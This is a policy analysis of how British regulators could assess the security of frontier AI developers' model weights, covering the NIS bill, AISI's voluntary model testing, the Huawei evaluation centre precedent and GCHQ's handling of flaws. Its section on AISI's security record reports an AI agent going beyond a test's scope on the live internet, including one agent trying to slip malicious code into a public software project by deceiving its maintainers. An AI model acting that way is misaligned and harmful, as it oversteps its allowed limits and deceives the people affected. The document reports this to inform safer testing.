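Two days before the Lords agreed the clause, Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for the website UnHerd, that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. On Smith's reading, officials would have broad discretion to inspect companies and test their platforms, and could require developers to test their models. Smith wrote that a developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its AI model, or built on its open-weight one.

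The UK government factsheet gives a narrower account. It lists water, transport, energy, health, digital infrastructure and some digital services, along with the bill's additions. It does not mention AI developers as a group, though it does include designated critical suppliers. It also predates the AI clause by seven months, so it cannot show what the government meant by the clause. Official summaries do not decide what a law means anyway. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) cautions in its explanatory notes that they are not part of the bill and that Parliament has not endorsed them, and the same is true of the factsheet.

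Smith is right that, on the bill's text, being based abroad does not exempt a company. The bill covers companies that provide relevant services in the UK wherever they are established, as Travers Smith also notes. The critical supplier test contains no exception for AI. Suppose a grid operator used an American company's hosted model to balance supply and demand every minute and could not quickly do without it. A failure of the company's servers could cause a blackout, so a regulator would have a good case for designating the company a critical supplier.

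But if the grid operator's staff only used the developer's chatbot to draft emails, an outage would be a nuisance and the developer would fail the test. A regulator also has to designate the developer, which gives the developer a chance to object. Many developers sell through a cloud provider, which a court might treat as the direct supplier.

Smith's point about open-weight models is the weakest. A company that has downloaded a model can run it on its own machines without the developer's help. An attack on the developer's network would not interrupt that service, so the developer would probably not meet the test unless it also supplied updates or support. There would also be little point in assessing how well the developer protected weights that anyone could download.

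If a regulator designated a developer because of the risk of blackouts, the regulator's inspectors might be able to examine the systems that hold the developer's model weights, since a hosted model cannot run without its weights. The secondary legislation would determine whether inspectors could also test how well the weights are protected against copying. A duty that covered only continuity of service would do little to prevent theft.

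Britain would also have to weigh the risk that enforcement would lead developers to delay or withhold models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. These figures show that companies can release a model in one country and hold it back in another, but not that security inspections would cause more delays. Smith adds that the UK has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, which is true only if Google DeepMind counts as American.

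### Google DeepMind, a UK company with an American parent

Google DeepMind's research business in London belongs to a UK company owned by the American group Alphabet. British courts and regulators can deal with it more easily because it is British, but that alone does not make it a regulated person, and the UK has no general power to inspect it just because it trains frontier models.

The National Security and Investment Act does not cover Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because it applies only to deals since 12 November 2020. A later sale of DeepMind, or possibly a transfer of control within the group, could let ministers impose conditions if they showed that the new deal created a risk.

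The NIS Regulations offer a more promising route because they cover other parts of the group. Google's search engine and cloud business are both regulated kinds of digital service. The search engine uses Gemini models to write summaries, so the Information Commissioner could argue that the search service relies on the machines running those models, and that the duty to protect confidentiality covers the weights stored on them. This interpretation seems reasonable, though no regulator appears to have tried it. It would not cover an unreleased model on a separate research cluster.

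The location of the weights also matters. Google has data centres in many countries and does not publish where it keeps each copy. If a British regulator had a power over the London company, it could probably demand documents that the company itself held abroad. In *KBR v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), the Supreme Court accepted that Parliament must have intended the Serious Fraud Office's power to demand documents to cover those a UK company holds overseas. It also held that the power did not cover documents held abroad by a foreign company with no UK presence of its own, even though that company had British subsidiaries.

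The London company might therefore have to produce a network diagram from its own files, while its American parent could refuse to supply the access logs for a data centre in Iowa. Those logs might be better evidence of who could copy the weights. Parliament can extend a power overseas, but it must make that intention clear.

The size of any fine could also depend on the group's structure. For breaches of a direction, the government intends to start from the turnover of the company that received it and to set out when the rest of the group's turnover should count. If only a London subsidiary's turnover counted, a fine of ten per cent of it could be small for Alphabet.

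### A US developer with a London office

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies with offices in London. If such a company kept all its weights in the United States but let some of its London researchers use them remotely, the London office would be a security risk, because an attacker who took over a researcher's account might reach the American cluster from Britain.

No UK agency can inspect the office just because it is in the UK. If the company had duties under the NIS regime, perhaps as a critical supplier, a regulator could enter the office, question staff and examine their equipment. It could check whether researchers used physical login keys and whether anyone had left copies of sensitive files on a laptop. An inspection would be worthwhile, but most of the defences around the weights would be across the Atlantic.

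In a live test, a tester in London who used a researcher's account to enter the American cluster would need the cluster owner's consent. Without it, the tester could commit an offence in both countries, because the Computer Misuse Act applies to hackers in the UK even if their target is abroad. A British inspector's power to conduct tests would not be a defence in an American prosecution. Ministers can authorise GCHQ to act overseas under the 1994 Act, but that protects its staff from liability in the UK and does not make the intrusion lawful in the United States.

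The UK could still ask the company for evidence and penalise it for failing to meet a lawful demand. It could fine the London subsidiary or, as a last resort, try to restrict the company's business in Britain. Such a restriction would also harm British customers, including any essential service whose reliance on the developer had made the company a critical supplier.

American officials might be able to help. Telecompaper reports that the government wants to restrict international information sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance, which includes the United States. A British regulator that found a weakness in the London office could then tell an American authority about it. American law would determine whether that authority had the power to inspect the cluster.

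### A UK data centre that holds weights

Harrow Lane's position is simpler because the company, the building and the machines are all in Britain. If a specialist data centre operator owns the building and a cloud provider rents space there for machines that it rents to Harrow Lane, British regulators could oversee most of the physical protection around the weights, but less of what Harrow Lane does with them.

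| Part of the system | Who controls it | Could a regulator test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Doors, power and cooling | Data centre operator | Yes, once the bill is in force, if the site meets the threshold |
| Machines and the software that manages them | Cloud provider | Yes, under the existing NIS Regulations |
| Staff accounts, encryption keys and copies of the weights | Harrow Lane | Only if Harrow Lane itself is regulated |

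An inspector could confirm that no stranger could reach the machines and that the cloud provider's administrators could not easily read what was on them, but might have no right to ask about the shared emergency account that gave several Harrow Lane staff access to the cluster. An attacker with that account could copy the weights without entering the building or exploiting a flaw in the cloud provider's software.

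The power to direct would have the same gap. If the NCSC learned that a foreign agency had got into the cluster, a minister could order the cloud provider to look for the intruder, but could not order Harrow Lane, if it were unregulated, to close the account the intruder had used. The company would presumably close it once told.

The regime would also apply to a foreign developer's weights in the same building. If an American company rented machines there to hold a copy of its model, British inspectors could check at least the building's physical security and the cloud provider's systems. But if they found that copy well protected, they would learn almost nothing about the security of another copy in Texas. That copy might have different administrators and physical security, and a thief could get the model by stealing either one.

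The company could also send the British copy of its weights abroad in under half an hour over a fast connection, while a regulator might spend weeks arranging an inspection. In an emergency, ministers could perhaps forbid a regulated company to move the weights, but in normal times they could not make an American company keep its weights in Britain.

British assessors can examine a cluster abroad if the developer invites them, the owners of the machines agree and the work is lawful in that country. GCHQ's advisory function already extends overseas. For weights held in the United States, a developer's consent would give the NCSC more access than anything in the bill would.

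## Testing by agreement: access to AI models and the Huawei precedent

The UK has already tested technology companies' work on a large scale, relying on little more than their consent. Frontier developers give AISI their models before release, although no law requires them to. From 2010, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker Huawei paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff looked for flaws in its products. Both arrangements gave British officials access they could not have demanded, and US government decisions disrupted both.

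### What developers promised and what they gave

At the UK's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should help test their next models before and after release. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments are mostly about the risks of models, but the companies also promised to invest in cyber security and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights. They did not give any government the job of checking those defences, and neither summit produced a binding obligation.

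The leading developers have since given AISI extensive access to their models. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that it has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, it allowed only one non-American body, AISI, to judge the model's safety.

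The access can also be extensive. In July 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI published an account of this on 4 August. Anthropic continued to cooperate, and in October it released its own investigation alongside a further report from AISI. Cooperation by agreement can therefore continue after an embarrassing result, at least when the result is about a model.

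Developers had good reasons to agree. Government testers know things about weapons and state hackers that companies do not, and a developer would much rather hear about a dangerous flaw before a launch than after. CEPA adds that AISI's recruits from the labs helped to build trust. The possibility of legislation probably also encouraged developers to cooperate, because cooperation makes a law look less necessary. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Narayan, defended voluntary testing to Parliament on 8 July but would not rule out a law.

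A developer also gives up fairly little by sharing a model. Testers can use it while the weights stay on the developer's machines, and the developer can cut off access at any time.

### The interruption of September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, the first time it had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cites a Financial Times report that American organisations similar to AISI had received the model. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

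The US government had been tightening its control of new models since the summer. In June it imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Its sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*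 (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September.

The American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. That is reasonable when a model is very good at hacking, because early access lets defenders fix their systems first. The official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". This is hard to reconcile with AISI's record of testing American models before release, unless US agencies had usually finished their own reviews by then.

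Most of the press described a request rather than a legal order. The difference may not have mattered much to Anthropic, which had been under export restrictions three months earlier and had strong reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed the Telegraph's account that developers could again share models early without coming into conflict with the White House. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. The restored access covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, although Politico had named only Anthropic and OpenAI. If the request did extend to Google DeepMind, the company's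 London headquarters did not exempt it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. It was 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Nobody has published the dates on which the White House made and withdrew the request, so the true figure could differ from both.

#### The British government's account

Ministers described the episode as a success. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament about weeks of talks, which ran from a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to discussions at the United Nations in New York. The minister's phrase "to retain access" suggests that AISI never lost its access, which is hard to reconcile with what a British official had confirmed to Bloomberg. The statement did not mention the White House's request.

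Narayan also said that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models. The minister named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon and did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or the models of 22 September. Testing a model after its launch is still useful, but if AISI received a model only then, it would have missed the chance to get flaws fixed before the public could use the model.

Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that the institute's partnership with the US government was "very robust" because of Britain's membership of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The alliance did not prevent the interruption in access, though it may have helped to end it. Restoring it took a minister's lobbying and the use of a royal residence, and the government would not want to repeat that for every new model.

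### Why a security assessment would be harder to agree

A developer's consent to model testing does not cover an examination of the company. A security assessor would want network diagrams, access logs, interviews with staff and permission to attack live systems. The cloud provider would have to agree as well. Any party could refuse or withdraw, which could leave a serious gap in the assessment.

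An interruption would also do more damage to a simulated theft of weights than to AISI's work on a model, which can resume after 17 days with little lost except time. The testers in a simulated theft have to stay hidden while they move the file, which took 18 days in the earlier example. If the company suspended the test halfway through, its security team would probably learn about it, and the testers would have to start again against a team that was expecting them.

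Developers also have more mixed motives for agreeing to a security assessment than to a safeguard test. A safeguard test helps a company prepare for a launch, and the company can advertise the result. A security assessment produces a list of ways to steal from it. But the weights are among the company's most valuable possessions, so its leaders have a strong interest in finding those weaknesses before a thief does. That interest does not seem to have been enough so far. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, told the Guardian in October that the labs' defences would not stop a hostile state from taking their models. Irving is better placed to judge than most outsiders, though he was speaking generally and did not give evidence about any particular lab.

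The White House might be more open to a security assessment than it was to model access. In September it said it was worried that partners would get powerful models before American systems were ready. An assessor does not need to use the model, and better protection against theft would serve American interests. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, a foreign intelligence agency, and an administration that would not let AISI test a model first may be just as reluctant to let GCHQ study an American company's defences. A developer willing to be assessed would be wise to ask Washington before agreeing.

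### How the Huawei centre worked

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) is the closest British precedent for a long technical examination of one company by agreement. It opened in Banbury in November 2010 because Huawei was supplying equipment for important British networks and the government wanted to reduce the risk of relying on a Chinese company. Huawei owned the centre, which worked within a budget agreed with the company each year, but GCHQ led the appointment of its senior staff and directed its basic research.

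An Oversight Board has supervised the centre since 2014. Its chair sat on GCHQ's board and, from 2016, also ran the new NCSC. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say in a disagreement, according to the terms of reference in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018). The Board reported every year to the National Security Adviser and published its reports.

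Obviously, a testing centre that belongs to the company being tested may go easy on it. The government had several safeguards against this:

- Every member of staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that the intelligence services require. New recruits worked under escort until they had it, which usually took six months.
- The NCSC reviewed the centre's technical competence each year.
- The accountants Ernst & Young, paid by the government, audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. They looked at its budget, hiring and purchasing, and at whether Huawei supplied code and equipment on time.
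- The NCSC signed off the list of products to examine.

These seem to have worked. The auditors found only minor problems, such as late deliveries of hardware, and the centre's findings were often scathing. But vetting made recruitment harder, because few people had both the skills and the background to pass. Three recruits failed vetting in 2017 after they had started work. The centre had about 40 staff to assess one company's products in one country.

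#### What the staff examined

The centre did two main kinds of evaluation. In a product evaluation, staff studied one piece of equipment by itself, including its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. In a solution evaluation, they studied how a telecoms operator had combined several products, using copies of operators' networks that they built in Banbury. The NCSC wanted every relevant product evaluated at least once every two years.

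The results went straight to the operators, so Huawei's customers learned about the flaws in what they were buying. In 2018, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report listed many basic ones, including default passwords and errors that an attacker could exploit through publicly accessible parts of the equipment.

The centre also learned how Huawei made its products. When the NCSC, the centre and the operators visited the company in Shenzhen in September 2017, the NCSC discovered that Huawei did not properly control some security-critical software from other suppliers. The centre could identify a product's components from the code Huawei sent to Banbury, but finding out how the company managed them required a visit. An assessor of an AI lab should likewise ask to see how people work as well as what they have written down.

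Even so, HCSEC examined Huawei's products and the engineering behind them, but never assessed the company's own defences. It did not test whether a spy could break into Huawei's headquarters and steal its designs, which would be the equivalent of testing whether someone could steal an AI developer's weights.

### Why the Board could give only limited assurance

In its *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board advised that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks. Two years later, the Board could provide "only limited assurance" of this, and gave two main reasons.

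The more fundamental question was whether the centre had been studying the right code. A "build" process turns source code into a binary, which the equipment runs. To confirm that their findings applied to British networks, the staff in Banbury needed to build the source code themselves and get the same binary that the operators were using. They couldn't, because Huawei's process did not reliably produce the same result from the same code. Huawei had also been sending the centre only a subset of its source code. It delivered the code again by the end of 2017, and every new package contained more than the old one.

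This problem would come up in an AI lab too. An assessor could spend a month reviewing the approved design for Harrow Lane's cluster, but the review would be of little use if the machines were running something else. Signed attestation reports from the machines would help the assessor check what they are running. An assessor would be wise to insist on these reports at the start; HCSEC had been open for about seven years when the Board downgraded its assurance.

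The other reason was that some of Huawei's circuit boards relied on an old operating system from another company. Ordinary support for it would end in 2020, in many cases before Huawei planned to retire the products, and newly discovered flaws might then go unfixed.

The centre was looking harder and had better tools, so the lower assurance does not necessarily mean that Huawei's products had got worse. The HCSEC Oversight Board took the discoveries as a sign that the arrangement was working properly. Poor engineering was enough to lower assurance, without any suspicion of sabotage. Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post that the 2019 report ruled out interference by the Chinese state as the cause of the defects.

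### How slowly Huawei fixed the faults

| Year examined | Product evaluations | The Board's view | Progress on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | Limited assurance | One product that Huawei could build consistently |
| 2018 | 39 | Limited assurance | Repair plan for 4G base stations "unacceptable" to the NCSC and operators |
| 2019 | 42 | Limited assurance | 17% of the boards with the old operating system dealt with |
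| 2020 | 24 | No overall improvement in quality | A further 35% of the boards dealt with; eight matching product builds |

In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board expected Huawei to make all its remaining products build consistently by mid-2020. During 2020 Huawei supplied eight builds that met this requirement and committed to do the same for every official release from December. The Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) praised Huawei's progress on the old operating system during the pandemic, when engineers often had to visit the equipment in person. But another 23% of the circuit boards left the list because their support had ended, and a quarter were still on it.

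Huawei was much better at fixing individual flaws. In 2020 it dealt with every vulnerability the centre reported, and it rewrote some of the worst code. But its underlying way of working hardly changed. In 2018 the centre compared two major versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base stations. The later one was meant to include all the company's improvements, but it still had a significant number of major defects. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how it developed software. The HCSEC Oversight Board welcomed the money but called it a budget for "as yet unspecified activities". A year later, the Board wrote in its *Annual Report 2020* (2020) that it had still seen nothing to give it confidence that the programme would succeed.

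An AI developer might behave in much the same way. Harrow Lane would close its shared emergency account within days of an assessor finding it. But moving all research onto machines that cannot export the weights would cost far more and annoy its researchers. An assessor with no power to require the move could only report each year that it had not happened.

### What made Huawei cooperate

Huawei wanted to sell equipment in Britain. The government linked the use of that equipment in the main networks to an NCSC-approved plan for managing the risks, and the centre was an essential part of that plan. Closing the centre or withholding code from it would have put Huawei's British business at risk.

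This leverage worked better for gaining access than for getting problems fixed. Huawei's equipment was already in use across the country and operators could not replace it quickly, so a threat to remove it would have hurt the operators as well. The operators also made their own commercial decisions. One deployed a Huawei system for handling text messages despite problems the centre had found, expecting to upgrade to a later version. By the time of the 2018 report, the operator had not upgraded to any version the centre could evaluate.

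US trade restrictions eventually disrupted the arrangement. In May 2019 the US put Huawei's British company, including the centre, on a trade blacklist, which hampered the centre's work. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre to a new company that was not on the list, because this was the only way to keep it going. By then, further US restrictions, imposed in May 2020, had affected how Huawei could make its products, and the NCSC feared it could no longer give enough assurance about some of them. In July 2020 it advised operators to stop buying certain products, and the government decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks by 2027, although Huawei was still cooperating with the centre.

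### Does the UK have similar leverage over AI developers?

Companies do not need official approval to sell a frontier model in the UK, so ministers cannot do as they did with Huawei and offer market access in return for an assessment. The other incentives they can offer or withhold are weaker.

Government contracts are one source of leverage. A department could refuse to buy from a developer that had not had an NCSC-approved firm simulate an attack on it. But the British government is a small customer for these companies, and it increasingly needs what they sell. Narayan told Parliament that two pilots had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments, and announced an urgent extension of the work. If the government boycotted the best models, its own defences would suffer. Developers would find it harder to ignore a condition set jointly by the government,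 the banks and the health service. Even then, a contract would most naturally cover the systems that serve the customer, and the most valuable weights may belong to a model that is not yet on sale.

Data centres give ministers some influence too. A developer that wants to build in Britain needs planning permission and a lot of electricity, and the government could ask for security commitments in return for help with both. This would work best for securing the British site. A company that disliked the terms could build in another country, and even one that accepted them could keep its most sensitive model weights abroad.

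Reputation may be the most useful of the three. Developers tell customers and governments that they take security seriously, and an outside assessment would be better evidence than their own word. If one leading lab accepted an assessment and announced it, journalists would ask the others why they had not. This pressure depends on the public knowing who refused. In September, a Financial Times report revealed that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, but the public might never learn that a developer had refused to let the NCSC inspect a server room.

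The UK probably has the most influence over Google DeepMind, because the company has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London and would find it awkward to fall out with the British government. The UK has less influence over OpenAI and Anthropic, and much less than the US government has over them.

### From agreement to statute in telecoms

In telecoms, the government decided that agreement was not enough. Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act in November 2021, 11 years after the Banbury centre opened. The Act requires companies that run public telecoms networks and services to identify and reduce the risk of security compromises. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has to make sure they comply.

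Ofcom can assess a provider itself or appoint someone else to do it. It can order the provider to carry out particular tests or let another organisation carry them out, and it can require staff interviews and entry to premises. The provider must cooperate and pay Ofcom's reasonable costs. Fines for breaking the security duties can reach 10% of turnover. Regulations made in 2022 also require providers to test themselves at appropriate intervals, using techniques a real attacker might use and without telling the staff who defend the network how the tests will work. Harrow Lane would undergo a similar simulated attack today only if it volunteered.

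While the bill was before Parliament, uncertainty about it led to a contractual matter that limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC examined. The HCSEC Oversight Board objected that no contract or negotiation should constrain that choice. The board still expected the new law to improve the security of every supplier's equipment, and the NCSC thought HCSEC would remain essential alongside the law.

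The Act's testing powers, however, apply to network operators and not to the companies that make their equipment. Ofcom can order an operator to test a network that contains Huawei products, and ministers can restrict how operators use those products, but neither can use the Act to send testers into Huawei's offices in Shenzhen. A law for AI that copied this design would let a regulator test the cloud providers and essential services that run a developer's models, but the regulator would still need the developer's agreement to test the developer itself.

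## Security risks of admitting a state assessor

A developer with nothing to hide can still have good reasons to refuse an assessment, because it could make the company easier to steal from. An attacker who wanted the weights of Harrow Lane, the fictional London developer, might need months to learn how its network fits together and where it is weak. An assessor would learn the same things with the company's help and write them down, and an attacker who obtained that record could skip much of the work.

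### What an assessment leaves for a thief

The report on Harrow Lane would describe the shared emergency account, the research machines with incomplete logs and the location of every copy of the weights. It would be most useful to a thief in the weeks before the company fixed these faults. Some faults, like Huawei's, take much longer to fix, and a report on those could stay dangerous for years. If one agency assessed several labs, its files would be a more attractive target than the report on any single lab.

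Assessors also need accounts to read logs, inspect settings and start simulated attacks, and somebody could steal the logins. The security team may be slow to question odd activity on these accounts because assessors have permission to look around. If nobody closes an account after the assessment, it becomes a way in that no employee uses or watches.

Whether the assessment is worth these risks depends largely on what the company does next. The weaknesses exist whether or not anyone writes them down, and a capable state may already have found some. If Harrow Lane closes the emergency account within days, a thief who steals the report a month later will learn little from the page describing it, but if the company fixes nothing, the report will show the thief how to break into its network.

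### RUSI's study of outside access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, mapped the risks of giving outsiders access to closed models. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including AI engineers, evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier labs. Participants and other specialists then reviewed drafts.

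The study covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but excludes government regulators, and it is mainly about tests of models. Much of its analysis still applies to a state assessor, because a stolen login works the same way whoever it belonged to.

RUSI's matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. A "high" rating means the access is a primary way of making the threat worse, and an attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" access helps an attacker but is not the main route, and "low" access contributes only indirectly. The last column below applies the matrix to a security assessment, a step RUSI did not take.

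| Kind of access | Risks that RUSI rates high | Would a security assessor need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the model queries | Bypassing its safeguards | Rarely |
| Reading weights and other internals | Model theft; accidental exposure | No, if the company provides a stand-in |
| Changing weights and other internals | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; harmful use; access that outlasts its purpose | No, if the company provides a stand-in |
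| Settings such as system prompts | None | Some settings |
| Training data | Rebuilding the model's capabilities; accidental exposure | No, but perhaps the controls around it |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Only the company's analysis of likely attackers |
| Tools, network connections and login tokens | Access that outlasts its purpose | Yes |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts its purpose | Yes, in detail |

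Hurel and colleagues concluded that write access to a model's internals carries the most risk. Someone who can change the weights can plant a hidden behaviour or remove the safety training, and the change affects everyone who uses the model afterwards, whereas a user who tricks a model into ignoring its training affects only that session.

A security assessor can avoid that risk by testing for tampering on a stand-in, but can hardly avoid needing access to the infrastructure. RUSI describes infrastructure access as the hardest kind to detect and revoke. It rates the risk of model theft through such access as only medium, which looks too low for a tester who starts with an administrator's session. RUSI's matrix treats reading the weights and using the machines as separate kinds of access, but an administrator on a badly designed cluster can do both. The ratings are indicative, and RUSI expects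 people to revise them.

RUSI also uses a three-level scale of access, taken from earlier research, whose deepest level includes both the model weights and documents on a company's security architecture. A security assessor needs the documents but not the weights. An agreement promising "full access" would therefore grant too much access, so the agreement should instead list the systems and files that the assessor may use.

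Most of the study's examples come from outside AI evaluation. In one, hackers stole login tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used the tokens to copy large volumes of data. The example closest to an assessment is from 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers the full weights of its LLaMA model and the weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. However, no security assessment requires a developer to distribute its weights.

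RUSI recommends common terms for levels of access and shared standards for granting, monitoring and withdrawing it, with both revised regularly as evidence accumulates. Its list of controls is more directly useful to a developer and includes physical login keys, credentials that expire automatically, logs of each session, working environments that block exports, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches. Evaluators would also have to pass a check of their own security before getting access. AISI could ask the NCSC to check its security, but it is less obvious whose check of the NCSC would satisfy an American company.

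### AISI's own security record

AISI already has information worth stealing, because Anthropic and OpenAI have shared details of their safeguards with it and let it use some of their non-public tools. The best public evidence of how AISI manages risky work comes from the July 2026 test in which models acted against real people and organisations.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that seven models attempted 122 times in total. In ten of those runs, AI agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

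The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice unusual data leaving a test system until the morning of 28 July, up to three days later. Staff then responded quickly, stopping the runs and isolating the machines within an hour.

AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Faulty instructions explained only part of the misbehaviour. They led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task within the rules, but in other runs agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

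AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes. On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made them and could resume most of its testing:

- Staff have tighter controls on internet access, which they must now justify for each test.
- Monitoring runs during a test and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- AISI has reconsidered how it designs tests and the environments they run in, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

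AISI called this the first phase and said more work remained. Later that month, AISI (2026) set out a sound principle for that work: a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

AISI did not report that the incident exposed any company's confidential information, and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's other systems. But AISI had allowed an outside connection that nobody was watching closely, and a lab's files could leak the same way. A developer would want proof that the new controls also cover the computers where AISI keeps reports and documents. It might be somewhat reassured that AISI published its mistakes a week after discovering them.

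The incident is also relevant to assessors' use of AI agents. If they used agents to look for weaknesses at Harrow Lane, an agent that exceeded its instructions would already be inside the company's network. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials and emergency shutdown procedures that staff have tested. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Harrow Lane's control group should have its own means of shutting the agents down, because an assessor's staff might be asleep or fail to notice a problem.

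### The NCSC's place inside GCHQ

The NCSC's knowledge of state attackers comes partly from belonging to GCHQ, which is also the main reason for a developer to hesitate. GCHQ gathers intelligence partly by breaking into computers, and it can use software flaws that the makers have not fixed. If NCSC staff found a flaw at a lab, the NCSC would want the maker to fix it, but GCHQ's intelligence staff could want to use it.

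Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 allows GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, to use information it obtained for one of its functions in carrying out any other. If Harrow Lane gave the NCSC a network diagram to get advice, GCHQ's intelligence staff could in principle use it too. They would still need a warrant to hack the company, but the diagram would make the hacking easier.

GCHQ might be interested in the conversations that foreign targets have with a British AI company's chatbot, or in flaws in hardware and software that many organisations use. It probably has little interest in spying on the company for its own sake. The company's overseas customers may worry about spying even if it never happens, and the company could lose business.

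### The Equities Process

GCHQ uses its Equities Process, which it described publicly in November 2018, to decide whether to disclose a newly discovered flaw. The process starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. Technical experts from across the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, then consider whether there is a good case for keeping the flaw secret.

The experts look at whether anyone could fix the flaw or reduce its effects, how much intelligence it would provide, and whether GCHQ could get that intelligence in another way. They also consider how likely someone else is to find the flaw and how much damage an attack would do in the UK. If they disagree, a more senior board decides. The NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees the process, and can refer exceptional cases to GCHQ's director and, if necessary, the foreign secretary. GCHQ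 reviews each decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year.

This gives the NCSC strong influence, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, provides outside oversight. But GCHQ does not appear to publish how many flaws it keeps. It also exempts some flaws from the process, including those shared by a foreign partner that has already put them through a similar review.

How the process would apply at Harrow Lane depends on what the assessor found:

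- **An unknown flaw in the cloud provider's management software.** This is the kind of flaw the process exists for. GCHQ could decide to keep it, and Harrow Lane would remain exposed along with the provider's other customers.
- **A flaw in code that Harrow Lane wrote for itself.** The process could probably cover this, but the case for secrecy would be weak, because GCHQ could use the flaw only against Harrow Lane.
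- **A shared password or a badly configured server.** These are not flaws in a product, so the process does not obviously apply. The company would have to rely on the terms of the assessment to make sure it heard about them.

Keeping a flaw secret is also risky because an intelligence agency can lose control of it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret until somebody stole the agency's code for exploiting it. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but two months later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disrupt hospitals across the NHS.

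A developer can avoid much of the problem by having a private firm from one of the NCSC's schemes do the testing. If the firm reports to Harrow Lane first, GCHQ cannot withhold the finding, and Harrow Lane can warn its cloud provider the same day. This would not help with flaws GCHQ already knows about from its other work.

### Does the NCSC's work for banks and infrastructure answer the objection?

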